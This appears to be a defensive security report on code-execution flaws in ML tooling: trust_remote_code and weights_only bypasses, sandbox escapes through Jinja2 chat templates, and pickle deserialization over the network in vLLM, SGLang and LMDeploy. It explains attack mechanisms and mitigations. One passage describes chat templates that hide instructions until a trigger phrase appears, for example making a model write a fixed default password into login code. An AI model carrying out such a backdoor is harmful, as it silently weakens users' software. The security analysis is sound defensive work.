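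This second flaw was in the code that processes a file's instructions, and that code has to process an untrusted file before anyone can know what is in it. The attacker didn't need a forbidden function, so a more careful list of approved functions would not have prevented the flaw. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in the bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable. The trixie package is version 2.6.0, which includes the fix for the first flaw but not the second.

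PyTorch has other loading functions, and weights_only protects them only where the developers have applied it. One is `torch.export.load`, which opens exported models in the .pt2 format. In *Submit #774681*, ez-lbz (2026) reported that users could not require safe loading in this function. It could fall back to unrestricted pickle if the file's settings specified it or if the first attempt at reading failed. As with LightGlue, the file's creator could influence how much protection the loader applied. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) lists PyTorch 2.10.0 as vulnerable to this flaw, CVE-2026-4538, and notes that the project had not yet responded to a proposed fix when the record appeared in March 2026.

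### Which of these flaws a serving framework can reach

An attacker can exploit a vulnerable library on the server only if the framework calls the faulty function on a file that the attacker controls. Whether it does so varies by flaw.

The LightGlue flaw seems the easiest to reach. It is in a configuration class, and vLLM uses the Transformers configuration class for any model type that it has no class of its own for. The attacker's code could therefore run before vLLM determined that it can't serve LightGlue, an image-matching model. Serving only chat models doesn't protect operators, because the model's publisher sets the model type. LMDeploy also reads configurations through Transformers, so it may be exposed in the same way. Red Hat lists its AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI products as affected but doesn't explain how they reach the LightGlue code. Both are also listed as affected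 by vLLM's hardcoded True.

An attack using CVE-2026-4372 works only if Transformers builds the model. For most popular architectures, vLLM takes the configuration from Transformers but builds the model with its own code, so Transformers would load the malicious field without acting on it. The risk is greater when vLLM has no class of its own for the model and falls back to the Transformers implementation, although the attack still fails if vLLM overrides the attention setting first. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack with an ordinary call to Transformers, not through a serving framework. GCVE reproduces a Red Hat status of "known not affected", which Red Hat does not explain. The reason could be that vLLM never reaches the kernel loader, or that Red Hat's products lack the kernels package.

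The two weights_only flaws affect only weight files in formats other than safetensors. vLLM's preference for safetensors protects users when the publisher is honest, but a malicious publisher can leave out the safetensors files so that vLLM loads another format. Operators can avoid both flaws by accepting only safetensors files.

None of these records mentions SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, but both could still be affected, because people who write advisories for a library rarely check the programs built on it.

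Several other flaws in Transformers are further from the serving path. CERT/CC's notice describes one in `custom_generate`, the feature for custom text-generation code. Transformers saved the Python file to a cache folder too early, so if the user declined permission to run it, the file didn't run but stayed in the cache. A later load of a trusted model might then pick up the attacker's file. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) scores this at 7.8, the same as the kernel flaw, which ran code immediately. Serving frameworks mostly generate text with their own code, so they have little reason to call this function. The first version of CERT/CC's notice listed the affected releases as 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, and a revision changed this to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, so early readers using releases after 5.8.1 and up to 5.16.1 would have wrongly thought themselves safe.

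GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Transformers package* includes a flaw in the Trainer class, which called `torch.load` without `weights_only=True` when it resumed training from a checkpoint. The flaw affects only systems with PyTorch older than 2.6, and serving requests doesn't involve resuming training. The same list has four flaws from 2024 in which Transformers deserialized untrusted files, including one in how it handled configuration files for the vision model MobileViTV2.

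| CVE | Affected versions | Fixed in | What the software has to do | Reach from a serving framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with kernels | 5.3.0 | Build a model with Transformers | Possible only where the framework uses the Transformers implementation |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers from 4.53.0, according to Red Hat | 5.5.0 | Read a LightGlue configuration | Likely in vLLM and LMDeploy |
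| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 | Look for custom text-generation code | Unlikely |
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch before 2.6.0 | 2.6.0 | Read pickle-based weights | Possible when the repository has no safetensors |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 | Read pickle-based weights | Possible when the repository has no safetensors |

The last column is mostly inferred from how the frameworks load models. An operator who needs certainty would have to test the exact combination of versions on the server.

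Engineers may run the faulty code even if the serving framework never calls it. They often load a model directly with Transformers to convert, compress or evaluate it before serving, sometimes on the same machine or with the same credentials.

### Can a safe setting serve as a security boundary?

Developers and security researchers draw different lessons from these flaws. Some treat a setting such as `trust_remote_code=False` as a guarantee that untrusted code will not run, so they consider any exception a bug to be fixed. CERT/CC takes this view of `custom_generate`, describing the early write as a violation of a "security contract" even though Transformers did not run the file. Hugging Face acts on the same principle when it fixes bypasses and applies the existing setting to new features such as kernels.

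Pluto Security thinks that users should stop relying on the libraries' documented safe modes. It compares CVE-2026-4372 with the first weights_only flaw and finds that in both cases the safe mode did not control a neighbouring code path. It concludes that functions which load models or configurations "should be treated as code-execution surfaces by default", whatever the settings. It therefore recommends protection from outside the library, by loading models in a sandboxed process that has no production credentials and can't freely open outside connections. Yotam Perkal, its director of security research, told SiliconANGLE (*Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026) that organisations had spent years building policies on the assumption that disabling trust_remote_code makes loading safe.

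PyTorch's developers combine elements of both positions. Their security policy in release 2.6.0 states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends running such models in a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine. It ranks safetensors as the safest format. It describes loading with `weights_only=True` as "secure to our knowledge", though with a significantly larger attack surface, and advises against ever loading an untrusted file with the mode off. The developers also state that they do not consider the topics in this part of the policy, including untrusted models, to be vulnerabilities in PyTorch, yet they fixed both `weights_only` flaws. In practice, they seem to accept responsibility for the restricted reader but not for what happens when somebody runs an untrusted model.

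Hugging Face also limits which flaws it takes responsibility for. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) describes a Transformers function that converts checkpoints of SEW, a speech model. The function inserts text from a checkpoint into Python code and executes it. According to Snyk's *transformers@5.2.0 vulnerabilities*, the maintainers rejected the report, citing their security policy, and no version has a fix. The maintainers repair bypasses but don't promise that every function in the library is safe with untrusted files, so users have to know which functions are covered.

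The version histories support Pluto Security's position. If Red Hat's dates for the LightGlue flaw are right, every Transformers release from 4.53.0 until 5.5.0 contained at least one way around trust_remote_code. No PyTorch release before 2.10.0 had a weights_only mode free of both flaws. Someone who installed every update on release day would still have been vulnerable throughout both periods. Patching protects only against reported flaws, whereas a sandbox also limits the damage from unreported ones.

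Repairs have a better record, however, when they protect the dangerous operation itself. The kernel loader's new check applies no matter how the loader received the kernel's name, which rules out a whole group of future attacks. The flaws were also harder to exploit than trust_remote_code, which lets any publisher run code on the server by including a Python file. With that setting off, the publisher needs an unrepaired flaw, a server with the right versions and, for the kernel attack, an optional package. Pluto Security's two examples show that safe modes can fail, but not how often, because nobody counts the malicious files that a safe mode correctly refuses.

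Its rule also doesn't distinguish between formats, although switching to safetensors avoids both weights_only flaws. But Pluto Security is right about the loading call as a whole, because a single call to Transformers reads both the configuration and the weights.

The two positions conflict less in practice than in principle, because Pluto Security tells users to upgrade and warns them not to rely "solely" on the setting, but doesn't tell them to ignore it. They disagree about how to treat a server on which every known flaw has been patched. Someone who regards the setting as a security boundary would load an unknown model on that server, next to the company's cloud credentials, while Pluto Security would not. The history of both libraries supports Pluto Security's caution.

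A sandbox can't replace the setting either, because malicious code inside the serving process can read and alter users' prompts and the model's answers without leaving the sandbox.

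## Code hidden in chat templates

Most chat models come with a chat template, which is a small Jinja2 program. Neither trust_remote_code, which controls Python files, nor weights_only, which controls pickles, applies to it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers disclosed three flaws in which an outsider could supply a template to a server. The template could run code in llama-cpp-python and SGLang, but in vLLM the only reported effect was that the server could stop responding.

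### What a chat template does

A language model continues a sequence of text, so software has to turn a conversation into one sequence before the model can reply. The conversation starts as a list of messages, each with a role (such as user or assistant) and content. The chat template joins these messages and adds markers that show the model where each one begins and ends.

These markers differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model but use different markers. A model performs much worse with the wrong markers, so publishers include the template with the model.

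Here is a simple template with invented markers:

```jinja
{%- for message in messages -%}
({{ message['role'] }}) {{ message['content'] }} (end)
{%- endfor -%}
{%- if add_generation_prompt %} (assistant){% endif -%}
```

Suppose the list holds a single message, with the role `user` and the content `Name a river in Peru.`, and the program wants a reply. The template produces this:

```text
(user) Name a river in Peru. (end) (assistant)
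```

The double braces insert a value, and the parts with percent signs are a loop and a condition. The last marker opens the reply, so that the model writes an answer instead of continuing the user's message.

Jinja2 inserts the content of a message as plain text, so it does not execute anything a user types between double braces in a chat. The danger comes from whoever writes the template, usually the model's publisher, although some servers also accept a template in a request.

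### How a template can reach Python

Jinja2 is a Python library whose templates work directly with Python objects. One example in Hugging Face's *Template writing* calls `strip`, a method of every Python string, to remove whitespace around a message. Python objects also have internal attributes that lead to their class, then to other classes, and eventually to the modules the program has loaded. In an ordinary Jinja2 environment, a template can follow these links from a harmless string to a function that starts another program, without an import statement and without the server giving it anything dangerous. Security researchers call this attack server-side template injection.

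Jinja2 provides `SandboxedEnvironment` for rendering untrusted templates. In an example from Jinja's *Sandbox*, a template can call a function passed to it, but trying to read the function's internal `__code__` attribute raises a security error. By default, the sandbox blocks every attribute whose name starts with an underscore, along with some other internal attributes. A stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, also prevents templates from changing the lists, sets and dictionaries they receive.

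This sandbox is a set of checks inside the Python process and doesn't restrict the process itself, so a template that gets past the checks runs with all the server's permissions.

The checks still let a template call any function that the program passes to it, unless a developer has marked the function as unsafe. Transformers passes only two functions, one that raises an error and one that returns the date and time, but Hugging Face notes that programs can pass virtually any additional argument. If a programmer passed in an object with a method for deleting files, a sandboxed template could call it. A short template can also produce a very large output, so Jinja's developers recommend separate limits on processor time and memory.

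The sandbox also doesn't control what the template's output means. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes templates with malicious instructions that stay dormant until a trigger phrase appears in a user's prompt. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's investigation for the software company Splunk, gives the deliberately crude example of an instruction to put a fixed default password in any login code the model writes. A sandbox can't prevent this because templates normally add text to the prompt, though it is not remote code execution.

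The sandbox has also had bugs. Python's string-formatting method can read the attributes of the objects it formats, so Jinja2 has to guard calls to it. OSV's *Jinja has a sandbox breakout through indirect reference to format method* (2024) describes a way around that guard, which Jinja2 3.1.5 fixed. NVD's *CVE-2025-27516* describes another, fixed in 3.1.6, in which the built-in `attr` filter gave templates the unguarded method. Either flaw could let a template's author run Python despite the sandbox.

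OSV's *Jinja has a sandbox breakout through malicious filenames* (2026) describes a third flaw, which an attacker can exploit with or without the sandbox, but only by controlling both the template's file name and its content. The flaw is probably of little use against chat templates, because software typically passes them to Jinja2 as strings.

### llama-cpp-python (CVE-2024-34359)

llama-cpp-python lets Python programs use llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. It loads models in GGUF, a single-file format that holds the weights together with metadata such as the model's settings. One metadata field, `tokenizer.chat_template`, can hold a chat template.

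OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2024) traces the template through the code:

1. While loading a model, llama-cpp-python checked whether the calling program had chosen a chat format.
2. If it hadn't, and the metadata contained a template, llama-cpp-python tried to match the model to a format it already knew.
3. If it found no match, it took the template from the file and prepared it in an ordinary Jinja2 environment, without the sandbox.
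4. When the program sent a chat message, Jinja2 rendered the template and ran any code inside it.

The reporter demonstrated the flaw with a small Qwen chat model by replacing its template and leaving its weights unchanged. Chatting with the altered model created an empty file on the test machine.

*GGUF-SSTI*, a page in the security company JFrog's catalogue of threats from model files, says that loading the model triggers the attack. The code in OSV's advisory shows that the template runs only when the first chat message arrives. Testing an unfamiliar file by loading it without sending a message would therefore have revealed nothing.

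The flaw, which became known as "Llama Drama", affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. The developers fixed it in 0.2.72 in May 2024.

### vLLM (CVE-2025-61620)

In vLLM, an attacker could supply a template without publishing a model. The chat interface accepted a `chat_template` parameter that let an API client replace the model's template for one request. It also accepted `chat_template_kwargs`, which held extra values for the template to use.

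According to GCVE's *vLLM* (2025), a client could send a template with nested loops that used up the server's processor time or memory. Blocking the `chat_template` parameter was not enough to prevent this. vLLM put its own arguments in a Python dictionary and then merged the client's extra values into it. In simplified form:

```python
arguments = {"chat_template": "the operator's template"}
arguments.update({"chat_template": "the client's template"})
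```

After the second line, the dictionary holds only the client's template.

The reported effect of the vLLM flaw was denial of service, not code execution. The advisory rates the impact on availability as high and lists none on confidentiality or integrity. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates the flaw as moderate because an attacker needs authenticated access or some other way to supply templates. The Hacker News report on the later SGLang flaw describes vLLM's as the "same attack surface". That is fair, but readers could easily take it to mean that vLLM's flaw also let outsiders run code.

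The advisory doesn't explain why the impact was limited to denial of service. The likely reason is that vLLM rendered these templates through Transformers, which uses Jinja2's immutable sandbox. If so, a server running an affected vLLM with a Jinja2 version older than 3.1.6 would have rendered client-supplied templates in a sandbox with a known escape. None of these advisories covers that combination, but it could have been much more serious than the moderate rating implies.

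vLLM 0.11.0 fixed the flaw, but the way vLLM merged the client's values caused a second one. In OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025), the client used `chat_template_kwargs` to change a different argument, one that made vLLM tokenize the text during rendering. With a long enough input, this blocked the API server and held up everybody else's requests. The advisory suggests keeping the client's values in a separate dictionary until vLLM has checked them against the template, which would deal with the merging itself instead of one argument at a time.

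### SGLang (CVE-2026-5760)

The SGLang flaw was in reranking, which SGLang offers at `/v1/rerank`. A reranking model sorts documents by relevance to a query, and search systems often use one to improve a rougher initial list of results.

CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* describes an attack that starts with a malicious GGUF file. The file's chat template contains code and a trigger phrase. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, SGLang associates this phrase with the Qwen3 reranker. An operator downloads and serves the file. When a request reaches `/v1/rerank`, the phrase causes SGLang to use its code for that reranker, which renders the template in an ordinary Jinja2 environment. The template's code then runs with the permissions of the SGLang service.

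The request that sets off the code can be harmless, so even on a private server, the operator's own search application could trigger it with a routine query. CERT/CC considers servers that expose the endpoint to untrusted networks most at risk, since an attacker can send the request directly. An operator who tested the model only by chatting with it would not have run the faulty function.

The Hacker News and Wiz both give the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. Under CVSS 3.1, a score that high is possible only if the attack requires no action by a user, but somebody has to load the attacker's model. OSV's scorer counted that step for llama-cpp-python and gave it 9.6, the highest score possible when a user must act. The difference is small, but the 9.8 could give the impression that an attacker can break into any reachable SGLang server just by sending it a request, without also getting a malicious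 model onto it.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) shows that CERT/CC reserved the identifier on 7 April and published it on 20 April. SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC while it was coordinating the disclosure, and a 27 April revision of its note still reported no patch. According to Wiz, the project merged a fix two days later and included it in version 0.5.11. The fix replaces the ordinary environment with the immutable sandbox, as CERT/CC had recommended. Someone who reads only the 27 April revision would think the flaw has no fix, although SGLang has since reached version 0.5.23. MITRE's record identifies the affected software by a commit instead of a release number, so it is hard to compare with an installed version.

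Stuart Beck, who reported the flaw, has published a working demonstration. Wiz says several sources have reported exploitation, but it names only one website and no victim. It found no entry for the flaw in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, and it cites a statistical forecast of about a 0.5% chance of exploitation.

### A program inside a data file

The weights in a GGUF file are only numbers, as in safetensors. The format treats the metadata as data too, including the chat template, which is text stored in one field. The template becomes a program when the loading software passes it to Jinja2. Whether it is dangerous depends on the environment in which Jinja2 runs it.

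The same file can therefore be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. JFrog notes that a malicious GGUF template doesn't run code in the patched llama-cpp-python or in Ollama, another program for running models. Its page also describes Llama Drama as the only publicly known case of its kind, which stopped being true when the SGLang flaw was disclosed. A list of safe programs doesn't establish that a file is safe, because the next program may have its own rendering code.

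The problem extends beyond GGUF. According to Hugging Face, Transformers saves a model's template in `tokenizer_config.json`, so a repository with safetensors weights and no Python files can also contain one. Jinja also has implementations in other languages, including JavaScript and Rust. Templates rendered by those implementations have no Python objects to reach, which removes this route, though other bugs remain possible.

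Two surveys looked for malicious templates on Hugging Face's hub. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) covered more than 116,000 GGUF models soon after the Llama Drama flaw became public. About 40% had a chat template. The analysts ran the templates in a sandbox and searched them for suspicious text, which flagged about 70 models. Only one was dangerous, a demonstration uploaded by the person who had reported the flaw.

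Hodgkinson examined metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models, using counts from January 2026. Nearly all had some kind of template. He removed duplicates and compared the rest to narrow them to roughly 50 worth inspecting, and found no malicious ones. He was looking mainly for hidden instructions to the model, and his result is reliable only if the filtering kept any unusual templates.

Together, the surveys are good evidence that malicious templates were rare among public GGUF files when the researchers looked. They don't cover templates in other kinds of repository, privately shared files, or anything uploaded since. Hodgkinson's model count predates the publication of the SGLang flaw, which gave attackers a new reason to write such templates.

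### Versions and settings that close the path

| Software | CVE | Who supplies the template | Reported effect | Affected versions | Fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| llama-cpp-python | CVE-2024-34359 | Model publisher | Code execution | 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 | 0.2.72 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-61620 | API client | Denial of service | 0.5.1 up to, but not including, 0.11.0 | 0.11.0 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-5760 | Model publisher | Code execution | Before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 |

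Operators also need Jinja2 3.1.6 or later, because the sandbox's security depends on the installed version of the library. They have to check this separately, since the serving framework's version number doesn't show which version of Jinja2 is installed.

Anyone who can't upgrade llama-cpp-python can choose a built-in chat format in the program that loads the model, because the code in OSV's advisory uses the model file's template only when the program hasn't chosen a format. vLLM operators can keep the server from accepting clients' templates by leaving `--trust-request-chat-template` off, which is the default in current versions.

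For older versions of SGLang, Wiz recommends restricting access to `/v1/rerank` and loading only trusted models. The restriction has to cover internal applications too, because their requests can trigger the template. Upgrading to 0.5.11 fixes the template flaw but may not fix SGLang's tokenizer retry.

Developers can look for the same mistake by searching their code for `jinja2.Environment` and checking where each template comes from. llama-cpp-python and SGLang both made it in their own rendering code, and SGLang's flaw became public almost two years after llama-cpp-python's fix.

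## Flaws that let network peers and API clients run code on a running server

An attacker may need only a connection to a running server to execute code on it, whereas a malicious model file does nothing until somebody loads it. The attacker sends a message to a port that the server's own processes use, or an unusual request to the public interface, and the server runs the attacker's code while processing it. Disabling trust_remote_code, using safetensors and serving a thoroughly reviewed model do not protect against these attacks.

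Most flaws of this kind that researchers reported between 2024 and 2026 come from sending Python objects between processes as pickle.

### Why the processes exchange Python objects

Serving frameworks run a worker process for each GPU because a large model's weights may not fit on one GPU. They handle web requests in a separate process so that a slow client doesn't leave the GPUs idle. If the model is too big for one machine, these processes run on several.

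Some operators also split the work of answering a single request. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its reply one token at a time, which depends more on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Running the two stages on different machines lets the operator tune each separately, but the first machine then has to send the second the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for the text so far. Giving the image encoder its own machine or letting several servers share one cache also adds a network channel.

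The messages on these channels start as Python objects, such as a request with its text, settings and arrays. A developer could define a format for each kind of message and write code to convert it. ZeroMQ's Python library offers a much quicker way:

```python
socket.send_pyobj(request)      # in the sending process
request = socket.recv_pyobj()   # in the receiving process
```

These two lines work for almost any object. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reproduces the source of the second function, which reads bytes from the socket and passes them to pickle, so anyone who can get bytes to the receiver can run code there. According to Oligo, the library's documentation rarely warns about this.

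The danger of the receiving line depends on where the socket listens. A machine has one network interface for each network it belongs to, plus an internal one at 127.0.0.1 (localhost) that only its own programs can use. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of them. Using pickle between processes on localhost is a modest risk, because an attacker who can connect is already running code on the machine. If a developer extends the same code to several machines and the socket starts to listen on the network, anyone who can connect to it can run code on the server.

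### ShadowMQ, one mistake in several projects

Oligo's researchers first noticed this combination in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. Meta fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-50050) by replacing pickle with JSON. The researchers then found that vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Modular's MAX and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve also unpickled messages from unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets, a pattern they called ShadowMQ.

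Oligo's post attributes the whole chain of flaws to developers copying code from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and MAX borrowed from both. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Oligo traced direct copying in at least a few cases. This evidence does not show that copying caused all the flaws. The post traces no copying for TensorRT-LLM, and developers who chose the same convenient function could have made the same mistake independently. A search that only follows copied files would miss any independent cases.

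Modular fixed the flaw in MAX by switching to msgpack, a compact format for plain data (CVE-2025-60455), while Nvidia added an HMAC check to TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254). With HMAC, the sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over a process that holds it can still send a malicious pickle to other processes.

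vLLM's developers left the faulty code as it was. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces their advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-30165. Only vLLM's older V0 engine had it, and only when the operator spread a model across several machines. vLLM had turned V0 off by default in version 0.8.0, and the developers judged that a fix would be too invasive. They told operators who still used this arrangement to keep it on a secure network. Oligo's timeline counts the flaw as fixed because the newer V1 engine had become the default, which was little comfort to anyone who had switched back to V0. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version.

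This flaw was also harder to exploit than Oligo's general description implies. The secondary machines connected to a socket on the primary machine and unpickled whatever that machine sent. An attacker therefore had to take over the primary machine or trick the local network into redirecting its traffic, rather than simply connect to a secondary machine and send it a message. The danger was that a break-in on one machine would spread to the whole deployment.

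### SGLang's sockets in 2026

SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis but made only incomplete fixes, according to Oligo. Over the following year, researchers kept finding other SGLang sockets that used pickle.

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found two such flaws in SGLang in February 2026. CVE-2026-3059 was in the server that generates images and video. Starting this server also started a ZeroMQ broker, by default on the port one above the web interface's, and the broker unpickled every message without first checking it. The `broker_host` setting appeared to control the broker's address, but the code ignored it and the broker listened on all interfaces.

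CVE-2026-3060 was the same flaw in the SGLang component that receives data from a separate encoder. Operators turn this component on with `--encoder-transfer-backend zmq_to_scheduler`. Different developers maintained it, and Orca warned that the two fixes might arrive at different times. An ordinary text-only SGLang server runs neither component.

Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC added a third flaw to the disclosure while coordinating it. CVE-2026-3989 was in a debugging script that replays crash records from a pickle file, so an attacker had to get an engineer to load a malicious file. It was less dangerous, but it was consistent with Orca's finding that SGLang's code called pickle's loading function in more than twenty places.

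CERT/CC revised its notice on 7 April to say that version 0.5.10 fixes all three flaws. Orca's post reports that no fix was available, which was true in March.

The repair did not cover the scheduler, which received jobs from the broker through its own ZeroMQ socket and also unpickled them. Antiproof, whose researchers had found the broker flaw independently, reported this second flaw as CVE-2026-7301. CERT/CC says the scheduler listens on 0.0.0.0 by default, whereas Antiproof says the default in the code is 127.0.0.1 but every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide uses `--host 0.0.0.0`. Antiproof's account is more specific and would explain CERT/CC's, because anyone who follows the guide gets the exposed setting.

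In July the same problem appeared in a backup system for models built from many "experts", sub-networks that SGLang can spread across GPUs. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes a socket that listened without authentication on an address other machines could reach (CVE-2026-14890). An attack works only if the operator has enabled the backup system. No patch existed when CERT/CC published the notice.

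By then SGLang's developers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack throughout the code. But `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` was still true by default, so SGLang kept using pickle unless the operator disabled the setting. CERT/CC mentions this default in two notices on SGLang and recommends disabling the setting.

An attacker broke into the AI company NEAR AI in November 2026 through a code-execution flaw in SGLang, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company has not given a CVE number or the affected versions, so it is unclear which flaw the attacker used.

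### Why filtering pickle is weaker than replacing it

Developers who want to keep using pickle can restrict it. SGLang's SafeUnpickler class, for example, is a pickle reader meant to refuse dangerous content. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969* describes a flaw that let attackers get past it with crafted pickles and run code without logging in. Action1 doesn't explain how, but such a bypass is unsurprising because restricted readers have some general weaknesses.

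In simplified form, with invented names, the receiver can handle a message in two ways:

```python
# Filtered pickle: the message chooses the function
if message.function in APPROVED:
    result = message.function(*message.arguments)

# Plain data: the receiver chooses what to build
fields = json.loads(message)
result = Request(text=str(fields["text"]))
```

In the first version, the sender still decides which approved functions run, in what order and with what arguments, so the filter is safe only if no such combination does harm. This is hard to establish for a serving framework, whose messages contain arrays and other objects from large libraries. Rebuilding these objects takes many functions, and the server breaks if the developer leaves one out. Developers are therefore tempted to approve a whole library at once, including functions that nobody has examined. A later version of the library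 may add more.

Even a perfect list wouldn't guarantee safety. PyTorch's restricted reader uses an approved list, but one of its two flaws let a file corrupt memory without calling any forbidden function.

In the second version, JSON gives the receiver only text, numbers, lists and dictionaries. A malicious sender cannot name a function for the receiver to call, but can still send absurd values, so the receiver should check for them. The drawback is that developers have to define every message and convert arrays to bytes and back. Processes that use the old format also can't exchange messages with those that use the new one.

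That last difficulty led Cullen to compromise in the patch he proposed for SGLang's broker. The code would try to read each message as msgpack and fall back to pickle if that failed. Orca points out that this does not close the hole, because an attacker can send a pickle, which fails to parse as msgpack and so reaches the old code. The patch also made the broker listen on localhost by default, and this was the useful protection. Orca considers the fallback acceptable as a transition once that change is in place.

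Checking an object's type after unpickling it doesn't prevent code execution. LMDeploy's processes used `recv_pyobj` to exchange messages about the KV cache, then checked that each received object had the expected type. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that pickle has already called any function specified in the message by the time that check runs. LMDeploy 0.16.0 replaced pickle with JSON and checks each message against a fixed set of fields.

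### Channels that were less private than they looked

LMDeploy's flaw was unusual because the receiving process connected outwards to an address given in an HTTP request, instead of waiting for connections. The web interface accepted such requests without a login unless the operator had set API keys, so an attacker could make the server connect to the attacker's machine and collect a malicious pickle there. Blocking incoming connections to the ZeroMQ port would not have prevented this. HOL points out that adding ZeroMQ's own authentication would not have been enough by itself, because the server would have authenticated to whatever machine the request named.

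vLLM's PyNcclPipe, which transferred KV caches between machines, could expose a server to remote code execution even if the operator followed the instructions and set a private address with `--kv-ip`. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* explains that vLLM used PyTorch's TCPStore, a service that lets processes find each other and exchange messages. TCPStore used the given address only for connecting as a client and listened on every network interface regardless. PyNcclPipe unpickled the messages that arrived this way, which could let a sender run code on the server.

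Three parties independently reported the flaw (CVE-2025-47277). Only the V0 engine with this integration was vulnerable. vLLM 0.8.5 forces the socket to bind to the address the operator chose. This limits who can connect, but OSV doesn't list any change to the use of pickle.

vLLM's integration with Mooncake, another system for moving KV caches between machines, needed two repairs. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* describes the earlier flaw, in which the receiving function passed raw network bytes to pickle with no control over who had sent them. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* describes the later one, CVE-2025-32444, in which the integration again used pickle over unsecured ZeroMQ sockets, and the sockets listened on all interfaces. vLLM 0.8.5 fixed that one too.

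LMCache stores KV caches so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. It can run inside a vLLM process, where it opens no port, or as a standalone server that several workers share. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports a flaw in the standalone server, tracked as CVE-2026-105192. The server listens on localhost by default, but sharing a cache between machines requires a routable address, and LMCache's own example for Kubernetes (which runs software across a cluster of machines) made it listen on every interface. The server process ran as root in the official container images.

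LMCache's messages were in msgpack, a format that lets a program define extra types. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) explains that LMCache had defined one whose content it unpickled. Using a safe format is therefore weak evidence that a project is safe until somebody has checked for such exceptions. The Hacker News reported on 7 October 2026 that no fix existed, but version 0.5.6 was out by 16 October. It removes pickle from these messages and accepts only a fixed list of types. The developers also changed the example deployments to listen on localhost and stopped running the containers as root.

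The same pattern can occur without ZeroMQ. LightLLM, another serving framework, has a Config Server that accepts WebSocket connections, which are two-way connections that begin as web requests. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), the server's `/visual_register` path required no login and passed the first message from any client straight to pickle. A search for ZeroMQ functions would not have found this flaw. The September 2026 record lists versions up to 1.2.0 as affected and does not list a fixed version.

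### Code that arrives in a request

API clients normally can't reach these internal channels, but some frameworks have accepted code, or something close to it, through the public interface.

SGLang's custom logit processor is the plainest case. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A logit processor is a function that adjusts these scores, for example to forbid certain words. SGLang lets the client send its own function in a request field, serialized with dill, a library that extends pickle to cover functions. SGLang then deserializes the function and calls it (CVE-2026-7304).

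The feature is meant to run the client's function, so it is hard to call this a parsing mistake. Replacing dill with a safer format would not help as long as the message had to contain a program. The developers could instead offer a fixed set of processors and let clients choose one by name. SGLang leaves the feature off unless the operator passes `--enable-custom-logit-processor`, but Antiproof notes that SGLang's documentation recommends this flag for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. An operator who follows that advice on a public server lets every client run Python there.

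Antiproof reported a third flaw with these two. When a client uploaded an image for editing, SGLang's image and video server used the client's file name without checking it, so the client could write a file anywhere the server process had permission to (CVE-2026-7302). This can lead to code execution if the attacker overwrites a file that some program later runs.

SGLang's dumper is a debugging tool that records values from inside a running model. A user can narrow down what it records by sending a filter expression, which SGLang evaluates as Python code. The developers had tried to restrict what the expression could use. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes how an attacker could escape these restrictions through a function the expression was allowed to call, because Python functions carry references to the module they came from. The attacker's code runs in the scheduler the next time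 the model processes a request. Chat templates can escape from an ordinary Jinja2 environment in much the same way.

The dumper accepts expressions over the network only if the operator has set `DUMPER_SERVER_PORT`, and it doesn't require a login. Action1 also lists CVE-2026-15971, a code-execution flaw in the dumper with a public demonstration. It may be the same weakness under another number, but neither record mentions the other.

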